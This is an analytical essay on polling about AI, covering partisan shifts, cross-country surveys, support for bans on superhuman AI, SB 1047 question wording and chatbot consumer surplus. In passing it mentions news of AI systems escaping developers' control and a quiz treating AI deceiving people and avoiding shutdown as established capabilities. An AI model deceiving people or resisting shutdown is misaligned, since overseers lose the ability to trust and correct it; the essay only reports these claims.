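Most Americans want more regulation of AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate it, 26% said "about the right amount" and 8% said "too much". The share choosing "too little" was highest, at 83%, among those who expected AI to have a very negative impact. It was still 43% among those who expected a very positive impact, which is consistent with people wanting both AI and rules for it. Just over half of all respondents wanted the federal government, rather than the states, to take the lead.

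Pew found in February that 67% of respondents had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. This is a weak reason to leave AI to the industry, because about six in ten also lacked confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. In Gallup's survey, 27% trusted businesses a lot or somewhat to use AI responsibly.

Neither political party has won the public's trust on AI. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23% trusted the Democrats to do a better job with AI and 21% trusted the Republicans, but 39% said neither party could be trusted. Thirty-one percent approved of Trump's handling of AI.

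### Democrats and Republicans

Democrats used to worry less about AI than Republicans, but now worry more. In 2021, according to Pew Research Center (2025), 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. The figure rose to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025, while Republican concern fell nine points between 2023 and 2025. By June 2026, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. Only about one in ten in either party was more excited than concerned.

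Trump can account for only part of the change. He returned to office in January 2025 and has sided with the part of the industry that wants to move faster, which fits the fall in concern among Republicans. It also fits another reversal that Gottfried and colleagues found, in which Democrats have become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI. But Democratic concern has risen by 25 points since 2021, and 15 of those points came by 2023, when a Democrat was president.

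How far apart the parties seem depends on the question. On Pew's measure of concern the gap is seven points. It is much wider in these other polls:

- **Pace:** 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly.
- **Regulation:** 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans told Annenberg that the government had done too little.
- **Seriousness:** 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious" in an Economist/YouGov poll in September, described in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). YouGov uses an opt-in panel.

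Republicans may be nearly as uneasy as Democrats but less alarmed and less likely to want the government to act. Trump's rejection of a slowdown may have widened the partisan gap on pace, but it can't have created the gap on regulation, which Annenberg measured six months earlier. Most Republicans still favored caution on both.

Annenberg's researchers stress how little AI divides the parties. Their evidence includes a question about whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have handled various issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap is still very large, though it was the smallest for any issue they tested; the gaps for immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. The question probably measures loyalty to the two candidates more than views on AI.

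### Other countries

Two 37-country surveys came out within a week of each other in September 2026, with nearly opposite headlines. Pew's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) described widespread pessimism about jobs and inequality. Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported that optimism outweighed concern. Gallup carried out its study with Microsoft, which sells AI. In 34 of Gallup's 37 countries, more adults felt positive about AI than negative (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

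Both findings can be true, since a person may feel hopeful about AI and still expect it to destroy jobs. The choice of question matters as much abroad as in the United States. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that when Pew asked its concerned-or-excited question in 25 countries in 2025, a median of 34% were mainly concerned and 16% mainly excited. According to Pew Research Center's overview of the results, no country had more than three in ten mainly excited. Gallup's question makes the world look more welcoming of AI than Pew's does, so people on each side will prefer the question that supports their view.

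The surveys agree that Americans are unusually negative about AI. In Pew's 2025 survey, the United States was among the most worried countries, along with Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. About half of adults in each were mainly concerned, compared with 16% in South Korea. In 2026 Americans were the third most pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). The United States, Egypt and Palestine were the only countries in Gallup's study where negative feelings outweighed positive ones.

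Ipsos found a similar pattern in a 32-country survey, with people in Asia and Latin America more excited and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Ipsos runs its international surveys online. In poorer countries, people who are online tend to be more urban and better educated than the general population, so the results may overstate enthusiasm there.

Attitudes to AI vary much more within countries than between them. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed answers from about 42,000 adults in 29 countries to the same International Social Survey Programme questions. On average, 60% worried that machines and AI would take over many human jobs within ten years. The share ranged from about 43% in Finland to 82% in the Philippines, with the United States at 68%. Even so, differences between countries accounted for only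 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes.

That percentage sounds smaller than it is. In the usual version of the calculation, the share of variation that lies between countries is

V / (V + 3.29)

where V measures how much countries differ in the odds that a person worries (strictly, the variance of the logarithm of those odds), and 3.29 is a fixed allowance for differences among individuals. If the share is 6%, V is about 0.21. With an average of 60%, that would put about two-thirds of countries between 49% and 70%. So knowing someone's nationality says little about whether that person worries, but the same differences can decide whether worriers are a majority.

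The programme surveyed people from late 2022 to early 2026, reaching some countries before most people had heard of ChatGPT. This makes its rankings of countries less reliable than its finding about variation within them.

### Why are Western countries more worried?

*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people who often use AI tend to trust it more and worry about it less, and that countries with more users tend to feel better about it. Gallup's main puzzle, which it calls the "Paradox of the Worried West", is that several Western countries with many daily users are still among the most worried. Besides the United States, Pablo Diego-Rosell of Gallup named the Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta. In those six, positive feelings still outweigh negative ones.

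The paradox is possible because a pattern among individuals need not hold among countries. In an invented example, 60% of people in a rich country use AI often. Of those users, 40% worry about it, compared with 70% of everyone else. In a poorer country, 20% use it often, and 15% of those users worry, compared with 35% of everyone else. Frequent users worry less in both countries, but 52% of all people worry in the rich country and 31% in the poorer one. The remaining question is why both groups would worry more in the West.

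**Income** may partly explain why concern varies between countries. Pew found in 2026 that concern was especially widespread in high-income countries, and Southern (2026) notes in *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* that people there were also more likely to expect job losses. But there are large exceptions. South Korea and Finland are rich but relatively calm, while Brazil and the Philippines are much poorer but very worried.

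Income may matter because of the kinds of jobs people have in richer countries. GZERO Media linked the anxiety in advanced economies to fears that AI will replace office workers and people starting their careers. Similar fears might even help explain the anxiety in the Philippines, which has a large industry of call centres and other outsourced office work. But that industry wouldn't explain why Filipinos were also the most uncomfortable of all 29 nationalities with driverless cars and robotic surgery.

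**Trust in government** may reduce worry about AI if people expect the authorities to keep it in check. The American evidence only partly fits this. Democrats became more worried about AI and more sceptical of the government's ability to regulate it, but most of the rise in their concern came before they lost power. Annenberg's results also suggest that worry leads people to demand regulation whether or not they expect it to work.

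**Using AI** doesn't seem to have reassured Americans. Between 2024 and 2026, the share who used chatbots rose from a third to about half, while the share who were mainly concerned about AI hardly changed. Young adults use chatbots far more than older people do, and their concern grew the most. Diego-Rosell says Gallup can't tell whether experience makes people comfortable with AI or whether comfortable people choose to use it.

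Gault suggests that months of warnings from company insiders and news of AI systems escaping their developers' control have frightened Americans. The warnings and news may have added to the shift Pew measured in October 2026, but they can't explain why Americans were already so much more worried than people in other countries. Americans were near the top of Pew's ranking in 2025, and their concern had reached its present level in 2023.

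Another possibility, Diego-Rosell suggests, is that people who are already anxious about life in general may carry that anxiety over to AI. This would help explain why the United States ended up beside Egypt and Palestine, which have little else in common with it. Gallup's data can't separate fear of AI from general anxiety. If general anxiety does contribute, some American opposition to AI might ease if times got better, even if the technology stayed the same.

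### China

American supporters of racing often point to China, where the public seems to welcome AI. In Ipsos's 2024 survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. But Ipsos's Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and prosperous than the population as a whole. The government has also made AI a national priority, and some people may hesitate to criticise it to a pollster. The International Social Survey Programme's data can't be used to check the result, because they cover Taiwan but not mainland China.

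Results from neighbouring democracies make Chinese enthusiasm believable. South Koreans and Japanese, who have no reason to fear their pollsters, are more comfortable than most with driverless cars and robotic surgery, and few South Koreans are mainly concerned about AI. The size of the Chinese majority is much less certain. Ipsos asked about products and services, so even accurate answers would be evidence that Chinese people like AI tools, not that they want their country to build superintelligence.

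## Do people want AI more capable than humans?

When pollsters ask Americans directly about AI more capable than humans, most oppose building it for now, but far fewer would rule it out permanently. The size of the majority depends heavily on which other answers the pollster offers, and many respondents have probably never considered the question before.

### What the surveys asked

The most detailed survey appears in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), published in the same month as the institute's statement against superintelligence. Bryson Gillette, a communications firm, questioned 2,000 American adults by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The firm's full results, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), describe all the respondents as randomly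 selected, but random selection from a panel that people joined by themselves would not produce a probability sample.

Respondents first read descriptions of two kinds of AI. "Expert-level AI" works independently and performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, such as running a research project from start to finish. "Superhuman AI" significantly exceeds the best people at virtually all intellectual tasks. These correspond roughly to powerful AI and superintelligence. Respondents then rated the benefits and risks of each before giving an overall position:

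- **Expert-level AI:** 17% thought nobody should ever develop it, and 40% wanted developers to wait until they could prove it safe and controllable. Another 17% would let companies go ahead, either through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.
- **Superhuman AI:** 30% thought nobody should ever develop it, about 34% wanted developers to wait for proof of safety, and 16% would let companies go ahead.

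Only 5% wanted either kind "as quickly as possible", which is the position closest to racing.

Two earlier surveys found similar majorities. In September 2023, YouGov polled 1,118 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reports that 63% agreed that regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence, 16% disagreed and 21% didn't know. It also describes the question as being about delaying superintelligence, a much milder aim. In the same year, the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to AI and other possible minds, surveyed American adults for its AIMS survey. 63% supported banning AGI smarter than humans, and 64% supported a global ban on data centres large enough to train such systems. The survey did not define AGI for respondents.

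Bryson Gillette returned to the subject in late September 2026 with a survey of 1,000 registered voters. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The firm defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. The definition matters because President Trump was adopting "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI at about the same time.

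CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but there was also optimism about scientific advances. CBS asked about AI development in general, so its result doesn't contradict polls in which majorities oppose superintelligence. Someone can want AI to keep improving slowly but stop short of superhuman ability.

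Opposition extends beyond the United States. In Britain, an early 2025 YouGov poll for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, found that 60% favoured outlawing AI smarter than humans.

### How far does support go?

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters from an opt-in panel. The survey tested how people choose between two policies when they can't have both. The table shows some of its results alongside those of the Future of Life Institute and the Sentience Institute.

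| Measure | Survey | Alternative offered | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | AI Policy Institute, 2026 | No regulation | 78% |
| Slow, heavily regulated development | Future of Life Institute, 2025 | None | 73% |
| Regulation that slows AI | Sentience Institute, 2023 | None | 71% |
| Six-month pause | Sentience Institute, 2023 | None | 69% |
| Immediate pause until AI is proven safe | Future of Life Institute, 2025 | None | 64% |
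| Ban on AGI smarter than humans | Sentience Institute, 2023 | None | 63% |
| Temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's | AI Policy Institute, 2026 | No regulation | 63% |
| Superhuman AI never developed | Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Waiting for proof of safety, or going ahead | 30% |
| Temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's | AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |

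Support falls slowly as the measures get stricter, from 78% for standards to 63% for a ban. Support for a ban drops sharply when people can choose a measure between a ban and nothing. The AI Policy Institute's temporary ban, which would last until research proved more powerful systems safe, beat no regulation by 63% to 17% but lost to mandatory standards by 66% to 21%.

A campaigner could therefore claim that three in five voters back a ban, and an opponent could claim that only one in five do. The larger figure is the better guide if the alternative to a ban is to leave companies alone, and the smaller figure is better if Congress is considering mandatory testing instead.

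The standards in that question were also attractive because they were described as guardrails that would prevent people from using AI to make biological weapons and prevent AI from evading human control. A voter who believed this could choose the standards and expect the protection of a ban without losing the benefits of better AI. The central disagreement among experts is whether any standards could do this for superintelligence, but the question was worded as if they could. A respondent who doubted it might well have chosen the ban.

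In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, and 8% disagreed. That is hard to reconcile with the 21%, because the policy would amount to a permanent ban on superintelligence if nobody ever found a way to demonstrate control. Part of the difference is scope, since the temporary ban would also have stopped modest improvements on today's systems. The wording probably matters too, because "ban" sounds extreme and "until they can demonstrate control" sounds like an ordinary safety rule.

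### Fear of extinction

Quinnipiac asked in September 2026, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Roser reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, and concludes that 73% of Americans believe there is such a risk. That is reasonable, but a person can be somewhat concerned about something that "could potentially" happen while thinking it very unlikely.

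Other questions have produced very different figures:

- In 2023, 61% of 4,415 American adults told a Reuters poll that AI posed risks to humanity, while 22% disagreed, according to HotHardware's *Most Americans Fear AI Is A Threat To Humanity*. "Risks to humanity" could include mass unemployment.
- In the AIMS survey that year, 52% were concerned about the possibility that AI would end the human race, and 48% were concerned that it was likely to cause extinction.
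- In March 2025, 37% told YouGov they were concerned that AI could end the human race, in a result that the Future of Life Institute cites.
- In September 2026, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gave a figure of 63%. It probably comes from the Politico poll that Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, described two days later.

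These figures are a poor measure of change over time because the surveys differed in wording, sampling method and answer scale. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* is a better measure because it compares the pollster's own results from 2023 and September 2026. Fear of extinction rose mostly on the left, from 42% to 61% among liberals, and hardly changed among conservatives (45% to 44%).

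People may also fear extinction less than other dangers from powerful AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans, according to Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac. In the same survey, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Standards can address both misuse and loss of control, so support for them doesn't show which danger people have in mind.

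### Do people have an opinion to report?

Researchers at the University of Michigan interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many of them had switched sides between interviews, apparently at random. This happened most on the question of whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Converse concluded that most people had no view on that question and had picked an answer because an interviewer asked for one. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes.

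Superintelligence is even more remote from daily life than the ownership of power stations. In March 2025, a third of the 2,351 adults in a CBS News (2025) poll said they did not have a good understanding of what AI is. Some answers in several surveys are also hard to take as considered opinions.

The AIMS survey can be used to estimate how many people agree with whatever a pollster puts to them. It found that 71% supported government regulation that slows AI, but when it asked instead whether people opposed such regulation, 37% said they did. The two figures add up to 108%, so at least 8% of people would apparently agree with both positions. If everyone else held a firm view, genuine support would be 63% and genuine opposition 29%, so a majority would still support regulation.

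Some of Bryson Gillette's 2025 results are strange. When the firm asked whether possible human extinction was a good or bad reason not to develop superhuman AI, 23% called it a bad reason. Some of them presumably thought the danger was imaginary, but others may have misread the double negative. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and at least as many supported slow, heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both.

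The AIMS respondents also supported banning things that the survey didn't define and that few of them can have thought much about, including robot-human hybrids (72%) and "AI-enhanced humans" (71%). Both bans had more support than a ban on AGI. Many people seem to answer such questions out of a general wariness of strange technology rather than a specific view of superintelligence.

People answering without a real opinion can't explain all the evidence, though. Random answers would split about evenly, but in 2023 supporters of preventing superintelligence outnumbered opponents by four to one. A tendency to agree with whatever a survey proposes could have skewed that result, but it wouldn't skew a choice between two policies, and voters preferred a temporary ban to no regulation by more than three to one.

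When people describe their worries about AI in their own words, they rarely mention superintelligence first. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults in the spring. The largest group, 33%, was "concerned but mixed". Their most common worries were a lack of regulation, job losses and misinformation. A few people said, without prompting, that the builders of AI didn't seem to be in control of it.

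People who know little about an issue can also take their opinions from party leaders. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest in late 2024. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did. Learning more about the technology probably doesn't explain either shift. But 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans still wanted strict regulation, so support for regulation seems to depend less on party than trust in AI does.

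### The polls on California's SB 1047

Polls on a California bill in 2024 show how much wording can change opinion on an unfamiliar subject. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to make safety plans against mass casualties and other disasters. The legislature passed it, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Before the veto, supporters and opponents both published polls to show that Californians agreed with them.

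The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed SB 1047, used a poll by the firm Bold Decision. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) contains the full questionnaire, which 1,005 likely voters answered online on 9–12 August. They first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. They then read that the bill would create an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" and could fine small startups tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave the state. The question included no argument for the bill. Of the respondents, 28% supported the bill, 46% opposed it and 26% were neutral.

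The description was misleading as well as one-sided. The American Prospect pointed out that the bill covered only developers spending more than $100 million to train a model, which few small startups could afford. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, complained that the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring".

The AI Policy Institute had found almost the reverse in July. The question in its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) described safety tests, and liability for developers who failed to take precautions and whose models then caused catastrophic harm. It included supporters' warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In the institute's wording of the other side, opponents accused supporters of "fear mongering" and predicted that the bill would create red tape and make companies leave. With this wording, 59% supported the bill and 20% opposed it.

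The two polls together limit how many people could have had a firm view. At most 28% could have supported the bill under both wordings, and at most 20% could have opposed it under both. The remaining 52% or more either changed their answer with the wording or took no side in at least one poll. This estimate is rough because the polls used different samples and were a few weeks apart. A changed answer also doesn't prove that someone had no values to apply, since a voter could consistently favour safety tests for giant companies and oppose crippling fines for small ones.

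In September, the AI Policy Institute tried to settle the matter by writing a questionnaire with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* gives the agreed wording. The wording first mentioned audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general, then the opponents' fear that SB1047 would concentrate power and harm open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. The supporters' warnings came last. Of 1,018 likely voters, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

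| Date in 2024 | Who ran or commissioned the poll | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a sponsor of the bill | 77% | – |
| July | AI Policy Institute | 59% | 20% |
| Early August | AI Policy Institute | 65% | 25% |
| 9–12 August | California Chamber of Commerce | 28% | 46% |
| Late August | AI Policy Institute | 70% | – |
| 13–14 September | AI Policy Institute with Dean Ball | 62% | 25% |

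Support under the agreed wording was within the range of the institute's own polls and far from the Chamber's. This is good evidence that most Californians liked the bill when they heard a fair description of it. The order of the arguments doesn't seem to have mattered much, since support was only three points lower in July, when the opponents' arguments came last.

But support weakened as respondents heard more from both sides. After a longer set of arguments, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. When the pollsters named prominent people on each side, such as Elon Musk for the bill and Nancy Pelosi against it, the split was 48% to 33%. The lead had shrunk from 37 points to 15. The questions differed, so the drop doesn't show exactly how many people changed their minds, but a real campaign would expose voters to much more from both sides than a short questionnaire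 can.

The two sides also got opposite answers about who should regulate AI. In the Chamber's poll, 51% thought the federal government was best placed to make AI policy and 25% preferred the states. In the September poll, 47% thought California should take the lead if Congress did not act, while 34% wanted to leave regulation to the federal government. Many people probably prefer a federal law but would accept a state law if there isn't one.

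### Does the sponsor decide the result?

Organisations that want to influence policy pay for much of the polling on advanced AI. The AI Policy Institute says it aims to "gauge and shape public opinion" and to pressure lawmakers. Such groups can influence the result by choosing which questions to ask and which answers to publicise. The Future of Life Institute, for example, highlighted the 5% who wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible, although 16% would have let companies go ahead.

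Advocates' summaries can overstate what polls show. The campaign group Public Citizen (2026) wrote that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment". One of its main pieces of evidence was that 97% of Americans thought AI safety and security should be subject to rules. But people can want rules for something without opposing it, as they do with cars and medicines.

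More neutral pollsters have tended to find majorities on the same side, though sometimes smaller ones. In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults and estimated that 51% of the population would support a pause on certain kinds of AI research and 25% would oppose it. YouGov's questions had found 58–61% in support, and Rethink Priorities suggested that its more neutral framing might account for the difference. Quinnipiac and CBS, which were not promoting a bill, also found that most people were worried about AI.

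When the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, polled voters about AI, some thought the survey leaned towards AI companies, which isn't the bias critics would expect. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the same institute, argues that multiple-choice answers struggle to capture how passionately many Americans hate AI. If so, a poll can overstate how many people hold a view while understating how strongly some of them hold it.

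### Benefits and risks in the same question

A fair test of whether people want powerful AI would make them weigh the possible gains against the possible losses. For superintelligence, the 2025 survey by Bryson Gillette came closest to doing this. It found that 67% of respondents thought solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66% thought potential extinction was a good reason not to, so at least 33% must have accepted both reasons.

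The benefits of expert-level AI were even more popular. Eighty-three percent of respondents thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop it, while no more than 64% thought any single risk was a reason for developers to hold back. Yet more than three times as many respondents wanted to wait or never develop it as would let companies go ahead. Many of the people who want the cures must therefore support development only under certain conditions.

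Two other polls asked people to choose between speed and caution, though only for AI in general. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% wanted faster breakthroughs, even if that meant mistakes. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to managing AI's risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

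These polls are evidence against the claim that the public supports racing, because most people chose caution even when given the main reasons to race. But both questions made caution easy to choose. "Get it right the first time" implies that going slowly will work, and "breakthroughs" is less vivid than a named disease. Neither question specified how long the delay would be or how much it would reduce the risk. A harder question might offer a cancer treatment in five years with a 5% risk of catastrophe, or in fifteen years with a 1% risk. Someone with cancer might answer differently from someone with young children, but both would have to weigh the delay against the risk.

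### What happens when people learn and discuss first?

Deliberative polling tries to find out what people would think if they knew more. Its organisers give a questionnaire to a random, representative sample and invite some of them to a discussion. The participants read briefing materials, talk in small groups and question experts. They then answer the questionnaire again to show how their views have changed. qfrerichs (2019), in *Deliberative Polling*, proposed using the method for AGI and noted that past exercises on other subjects had often changed opinions a great deal. The post also cited a survey in which 38–40% of people had no opinion on AI development or were neutral, even after reading some information about it.

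Public deliberations on AI have tended to focus on tools rather than on whether anyone should build superintelligence. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together more than 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave. By the end, most participants accepted chatbots that act like humans, as long as users know they are talking to a machine.

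A deliberation about superintelligence would be harder to run fairly. Experts disagree about whether superintelligence would cure most diseases or kill everyone, so whoever chose the experts and wrote the briefing could influence the outcome, much as the sponsors of the SB 1047 polls influenced their results with a few sentences. Two opposing groups could write the briefing together, as Ball and the AI Policy Institute did with their questionnaire.

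A Bryson Gillette survey gives weak evidence of how learning about AI might affect people's views. It included a 16-question quiz on what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 72% thought developers should wait before building superhuman AI or never build it, compared with 49% of low scorers. But the quiz counted it as correct to say that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. People who believe those things are likely to be more worried about superintelligence, so the quiz partly measured worry as well as knowledge. High scorers were also older and better educated than low scorers. People who rated their own knowledge of AI as advanced or expert, by contrast, were more open than most to unrestricted development.

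## If so many people use AI, does that show they want more of it?

More than a billion people use AI, including many who tell pollsters that they dislike where it is going. Heavy use is good evidence that people want the tools they have, but much weaker evidence that they want more powerful AI. Defenders of rapid development give more weight to use than to polls, because using a product takes people's time and sometimes money, while answering a poll commits them to nothing. But people sometimes use a product they would rather nobody had.

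### The case for trusting behaviour

In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 24% of American adults used chatbots every day, including 4% who used them almost constantly. The share who used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026, though Pew changed the question slightly in 2026. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) describes similar growth during 2025. Between April and November, the share of adults who used AI daily at work rose from 15% to 23%, and the share who never used it in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38%. Most of the growth had happened by August.

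Many users think they benefit from chatbots. In Pew's survey, 30% of adults thought chatbots helped their productivity and 5% thought chatbots hurt it. Only half of adults use chatbots, so about six in ten users see a benefit to their productivity. Only 8% of adults thought chatbots made them happier, while 5% thought chatbots made them less happy.

Some people choose to use AI even when they aren't supposed to. The Up and Up's *Good luck banning AI* describes a survey by Gallup and University of Pennsylvania researchers in which 74% of young adults had used a chatbot in the past month. Of those, 16% had used one after someone specifically told them not to.

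Economists measure the value users get from AI as consumer surplus, the difference between the most a person would pay for something and what it costs. Even a free product can produce a large surplus. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimated it by asking American adults to choose between keeping AI chatbots for a month and giving them up for a sum of money. The average user wanted $98 to give up chatbots for a month in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026. Multiplying the later figure by twelve months and 115 million adult users gives a surplus of about $172 billion a year.

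Developers keep only a small part of the value. In an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Collis and Brynjolfsson put the consumer surplus for 2024 at $97 billion, compared with about $7 billion in American revenue from generative AI for OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. The companies' revenue is now many times larger, but much of it comes from businesses, so it partly reflects what employers want.

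The average was $124.50, but the median was only $11.40, which means that half of users would have given up chatbots for a month for that much or less. In earlier results that Collis presented, 44% of users preferred $1 to keeping AI for the month, while 12% would have turned down $400. That 12% must account for at least $49 (0.122 × $400) of the $98 average in those results, or half of it. The surplus is real, but it mostly measures how much a minority of enthusiasts would lose. It also gives more weight to people with more money, whereas a claim about what the public wants should count each person equally.

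The median more than tripled from $3.40 between July 2025 and March 2026. This is the best sign in the data that ordinary users value improvements in AI, since the models became much better over those months. Habit and pressure from other users could also have raised it. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, individual valuations then fell slightly between March and July 2026, while models were still improving.

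### What people use chatbots for

Most AI use is mundane. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), some of them OpenAI economists, classified a large sample of messages for *How People Use ChatGPT*. Nearly 80% of conversations were requests for practical guidance, information or help with writing. By mid-2025, more than 70% of messages were unrelated to paid work, up from about half in mid-2024.

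Pew's survey results for 2026 were similar. The most common use was searching for information (42% of adults). A quarter of adults used chatbots for fun, a fifth for medical advice and a tenth for emotional support. Among people with jobs, 38% used them at work. Campos and Singleton (2026) found that pupils in American schools mainly used AI for homework and writing, and teachers for lesson plans and administration.

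Today's systems can already do most of these things. Users would presumably welcome fewer mistakes and better medical advice, so the figures are evidence of demand for better tools. But with enough improvement, an assistant could do a job without the user instead of helping them do it, which is no longer what the customer bought.

### What a choice can reveal

Revealed preference, an idea the economist Paul Samuelson set out in 1938, shows only what people prefer among the options they have. If someone picks an apple over an orange at the same price, that doesn't show whether they would have preferred a pear.

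Companies are racing to build superintelligence whether or not any one person uses ChatGPT. Many people would probably choose today's tools without the race, given how many oppose superintelligence and use chatbots, but nobody can buy that option, so sales figures can't show how many people want it.

People can oppose the AI race and still have reason to pay for AI. Suppose a user would pay $50 a month for a chatbot and $500 a month for a slower race. If she cancels, she loses $50 worth of help and the race continues at the same speed, since one subscription makes no measurable difference to a company with millions of customers. So she keeps subscribing. Her payment looks the same as one from a customer who is eager for superintelligence, and the company can cite both as demand.

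Sales also leave out externalities, which are costs and benefits that fall on people other than the buyer and seller. Users have little reason to consider the risk that AI development poses to strangers, and the $172 billion estimate leaves it out. American regulators commonly value safety measures at $10 million or more for each death prevented. At $10 million a life, a one in 20,000 yearly chance that AI would kill all 340 million Americans would cancel out the entire surplus. The estimate also omits external benefits, such as new medicines for people who never use a chatbot, and those could be very large too. Users' current gains from chatbots are small compared with AI's possible future benefits and harms, so they don't show whether racing is worthwhile.

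### Use that people didn't freely choose

Some AI use isn't voluntary. Neither Pew nor NORC separates workers who chose to use AI from those whose employers told them to. Companies also put AI into products that people already use. Six in ten adults told Pew that they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, but the search company decides to put them there.

Little of the AI use in schools is probably due to direct orders. Campos and Singleton found that teacher training, guidance and school policies had lagged behind adoption, so many pupils and teachers were using AI before their schools had decided what to do about it. But a pupil whose classmates all use AI may feel they have no choice, even if no teacher has required it.

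That sort of pressure would help explain why young people use AI so much even though they don't like it much. In early 2026, Gallup surveyed more than 1,500 Americans aged 14 to 29. The share who felt hopeful about AI had fallen from 27% to 18% in a year, and nearly a third said it made them angry, according to The Star's *Gen Z is using AI, but doesn’t feel great about it* (2026). They may find AI useful but worry about its effects on their careers, or they may be in a collective trap, using AI because others do while wishing nobody had it.

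### The TikTok and Instagram experiment

The best evidence that such traps exist comes from social media. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, ran an experiment with American college students in the summer of 2023. The main results cover 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. The researchers asked each of them for three valuations:

1. How much would you need to be paid to deactivate your account for four weeks while everyone else stays?
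2. How much would you need if we had also asked all the other participating students at your university to deactivate theirs, for payment?
3. If you could decide for all participating students, including yourself, would you keep everyone's accounts or deactivate them all, and how much money would change your mind?

The researchers gave students a reason to answer honestly. For the first question, a computer would draw a random offer for one student at each university. If the offer was higher than the student's price, the student would leave the platform and receive the full offer. A student who overstated their price couldn't raise the payment, but could miss an offer they would have accepted. For the third question, the researchers promised to pay the other students just enough to cover their loss, so a student who chose to shut the platform down wouldn't hurt anyone.

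| Average among current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed if others are asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

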